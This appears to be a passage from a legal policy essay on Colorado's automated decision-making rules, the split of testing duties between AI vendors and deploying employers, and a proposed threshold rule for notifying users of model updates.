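Colorado's Department of Law, which the attorney general heads, had to write rules to implement the statute. Its August proposal, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), covered monitoring in the most detail. Under the proposal, a developer's instructions "should" specify methods for monitoring the technology, including, where appropriate, collecting and analysing aggregate data and reviewing the output behind a particular decision. The French retailer's comparison of women and men is an analysis of aggregate data, so a Colorado vendor could have met this provision by describing that comparison. However, the proposal did not direct deployers to follow the instructions. It also used "should" for this provision but "must" for most other duties.

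A company that builds a product on another developer's technology would have had to obtain that developer's documentation and pass it on. This could help an employer whose vendor relies on a language model, as long as the model's developer was required to write the documentation.

After comments and a revised draft in October, the Department adopted final rules on 19 November. The National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) summarises them as requirements for disclosure, data correction, human review and documentation, and does not mention a duty to test. The statute they implement contains no such duty, so the rules are unlikely to have added one.

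Under the adopted rules, the law seems to cover many hiring tools. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado’s New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026), a tool may materially influence a decision if the person who decides merely reviews its output. An employer can't avoid the duties by having a manager make the final choice from a ranked list.

The law's start date is more certain than the date when enforcement will begin. xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the rules to ask the court to block the law, and the attorney general may not enforce it until 14 days after the court rules on that request, according to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026). If the 28 days run from 19 November, they end on 17 December. Enforcement may be modest at first because the attorney general must generally give a company 60 days to correct a violation,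 and the legislature budgeted $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take less than half of one full-time post.

### Whether operators should carry the duty

One objection to making operators test is that it shifts blame away from the vendors that control the models. The vendor decides when to retrain, holds the old version and may forbid operators to run comparisons. If the law requires operators to test, a vendor sued over a bad update can reply that the operator should have caught it. Contracts can have the same effect when they make operators responsible for monitoring.

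In Colorado, if a person sues under state anti-discrimination law, the court divides fault between developer and deployer according to what each did. For example, if a court awarded $100,000 and found the vendor 70% at fault for a biased update and the employer 30% at fault for ignoring the notice, the vendor's share would be $70,000 and the employer's $30,000. Colorado also voids contract terms that indemnify either party for its own part in the discrimination, so the vendor can't use its bargaining power to pass its share to a small customer.

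The protection is limited because fault-sharing applies only to discrimination claims and most other contract terms remain valid. A clause requiring the employer to monitor the tool could probably survive, and the vendor could then argue that an employer who failed to monitor it was at fault. But an employer may be liable for its own omissions even without such a clause, so the law still gives it some reason to test.

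That reason is weaker because an employer gets no legal credit for testing. Under the 2024 law, a deployer that had carried out its duties was presumed to have taken reasonable care unless someone proved otherwise. Under the 2026 law, compliance is no defence to other claims. A test that reveals a problem also creates a record that a rejected applicant's lawyer could use. Lawmakers who want operators to test for harm voluntarily could protect those who do so in good faith and act on the results.

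The argument for operator duties is that only operators see what a system does where they use it. Ferrario and Hatherley illustrate this with an invented stroke-triage tool. A firmware upgrade on a hospital network's scanners changes the incoming images, and the vendor retrains the tool on recent cases. Its average performance improves slightly, but it now recommends transferring some elderly patients more often, which the vendor's overall figures don't show. Experienced staff soon notice that the overnight alerts have changed.

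Operators also have incomplete information. An employer can count recommendations immediately, but it never learns how well the people it rejected would have done the job. The vendor, like the clinic's vendor, has far more cases and would usually be the first to find harm that affects all its customers, if it knew which applicants were women. Putting the whole duty on either the operator or the vendor is therefore hard to justify.

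Cost is the strongest objection for small firms. Like small hospitals, they also have few cases to test on. Suppose a small company reruns 100 stored applications, 50 of them from women, and the update has the same effect as at the French retailer. The new version drops six women and adds two. If drops and additions were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 29% of the time, so the company would learn little. Even this test would require the stored applications, the vendor's permission and someone who understands the result.

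Colorado's 2024 law exempted firms with fewer than 50 full-time employees if they used the tool as its developer intended, did not train it on their own data, and gave people access to the developer's impact assessment. The EU has no comparable exemption from Article 26, but it sets a lower cap on fines for small companies. A large company that breaches the article can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, while a small one can be fined up to whichever is lower. Colorado's 2026 law applies to firms of every size but requires human review only where it is commercially reasonable. According to The National Law Review, the adopted rules make the cost of a review one of the factors in deciding what is reasonable.

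Nobody seems to have measured what these duties cost, which weakens the claims of both business and consumer groups. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce complained that the Department of Law had published no quantitative analysis and asked for at least a year to prepare after the final rules. Consumer groups wanted stronger rules, according to EPIC, a privacy organisation that filed comments with two others.

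### Update opacity

Ferrario and Hatherley propose a rule for choosing which changes users must be told about. They use "update opacity" to mean that even expert users can't tell why the new version of a model gives a different output from the old one for the same input. Announcing every change would give customers too many notices, but without any notices they would keep relying on habits learned from an older version. In Ferrario and Hatherley's view, the AI Act determines which changes need a new assessment, but not which of the permitted changes users should hear about.

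Their scheme begins with a profile of the system, a list of measurements such as accuracy, robustness and the results for different groups. A second step sorts the profile into levels. If an update moves the system to a lower level, the provider must consider a new assessment, a return to the old version or some other strong response. The proposal deals mainly with updates that stay within the same level. The provider compares the measurements at deployment, *m*(*t*₀), with those after update *i*, and tells users if the distance exceeds a threshold ε:

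$$\sum_{k} \left|m_k(t_0) - m_k(t_i)\right| > \varepsilon$$

The simplest measure they allow is the sum of the absolute differences. In the hiring example, the profile could consist of accuracy and the recommendation rates for men and women, with a threshold of 10 percentage points. The table also includes an earlier, smaller update and a later one that restores the original behaviour.

| | At deployment | First update | Second update | Third update |
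|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 81% | 82% | 80% |
| Men recommended | 30% | 31% | 31% | 30% |
| Women recommended | 30% | 29% | 22% | 30% |
| Distance from deployment | 0 | 3 points | 11 points | 0 |
| Notice to users | | No | Yes | No |

The second update triggers a notice even though accuracy has improved. If the profile had contained only accuracy, the distance would have been two points and the recruiters would not have been notified. How well the rule works therefore depends on which measurements are chosen, and Ferrario and Hatherley accept that no single method can settle that choice.

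The third update shows a weakness that they don't discuss. It returns the tool to its original behaviour, so the distance is zero and nobody gets a notice. But if the second version was in use for six months, the recruiters have adjusted to it, and the third will surprise them as much as the second did. The provider could fix this by also comparing each update with the version that users last heard about.

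Abraham and Bucknall's drift trigger also uses a measured limit, but it leads the developer to revise its documentation. Ferrario and Hatherley want the notice to reach people where they work. In the stroke example, doctors would see a short banner saying that transfer recommendations for patients over 75 may differ from before, with a summary one click away. Managers would get a fuller account and auditors a complete record. The hospital would acknowledge receipt, which matters if something later goes wrong. In their example, a junior doctor relies on the tool four days after an update without knowing about the update, and the patient deteriorates. The vendor can show that the tool met its requirements and the hospital that it trained its staff, but neither can show that the doctor knew about the change.

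The provider would still take the measurements and set the threshold, so the test would not be independent. But the scheme would create a record of updates that the provider judged too small to announce, which a regulator or customer could later challenge. Ferrario and Hatherley have not tried the scheme with real users, and they leave open which kinds of notice would help people who work under pressure.
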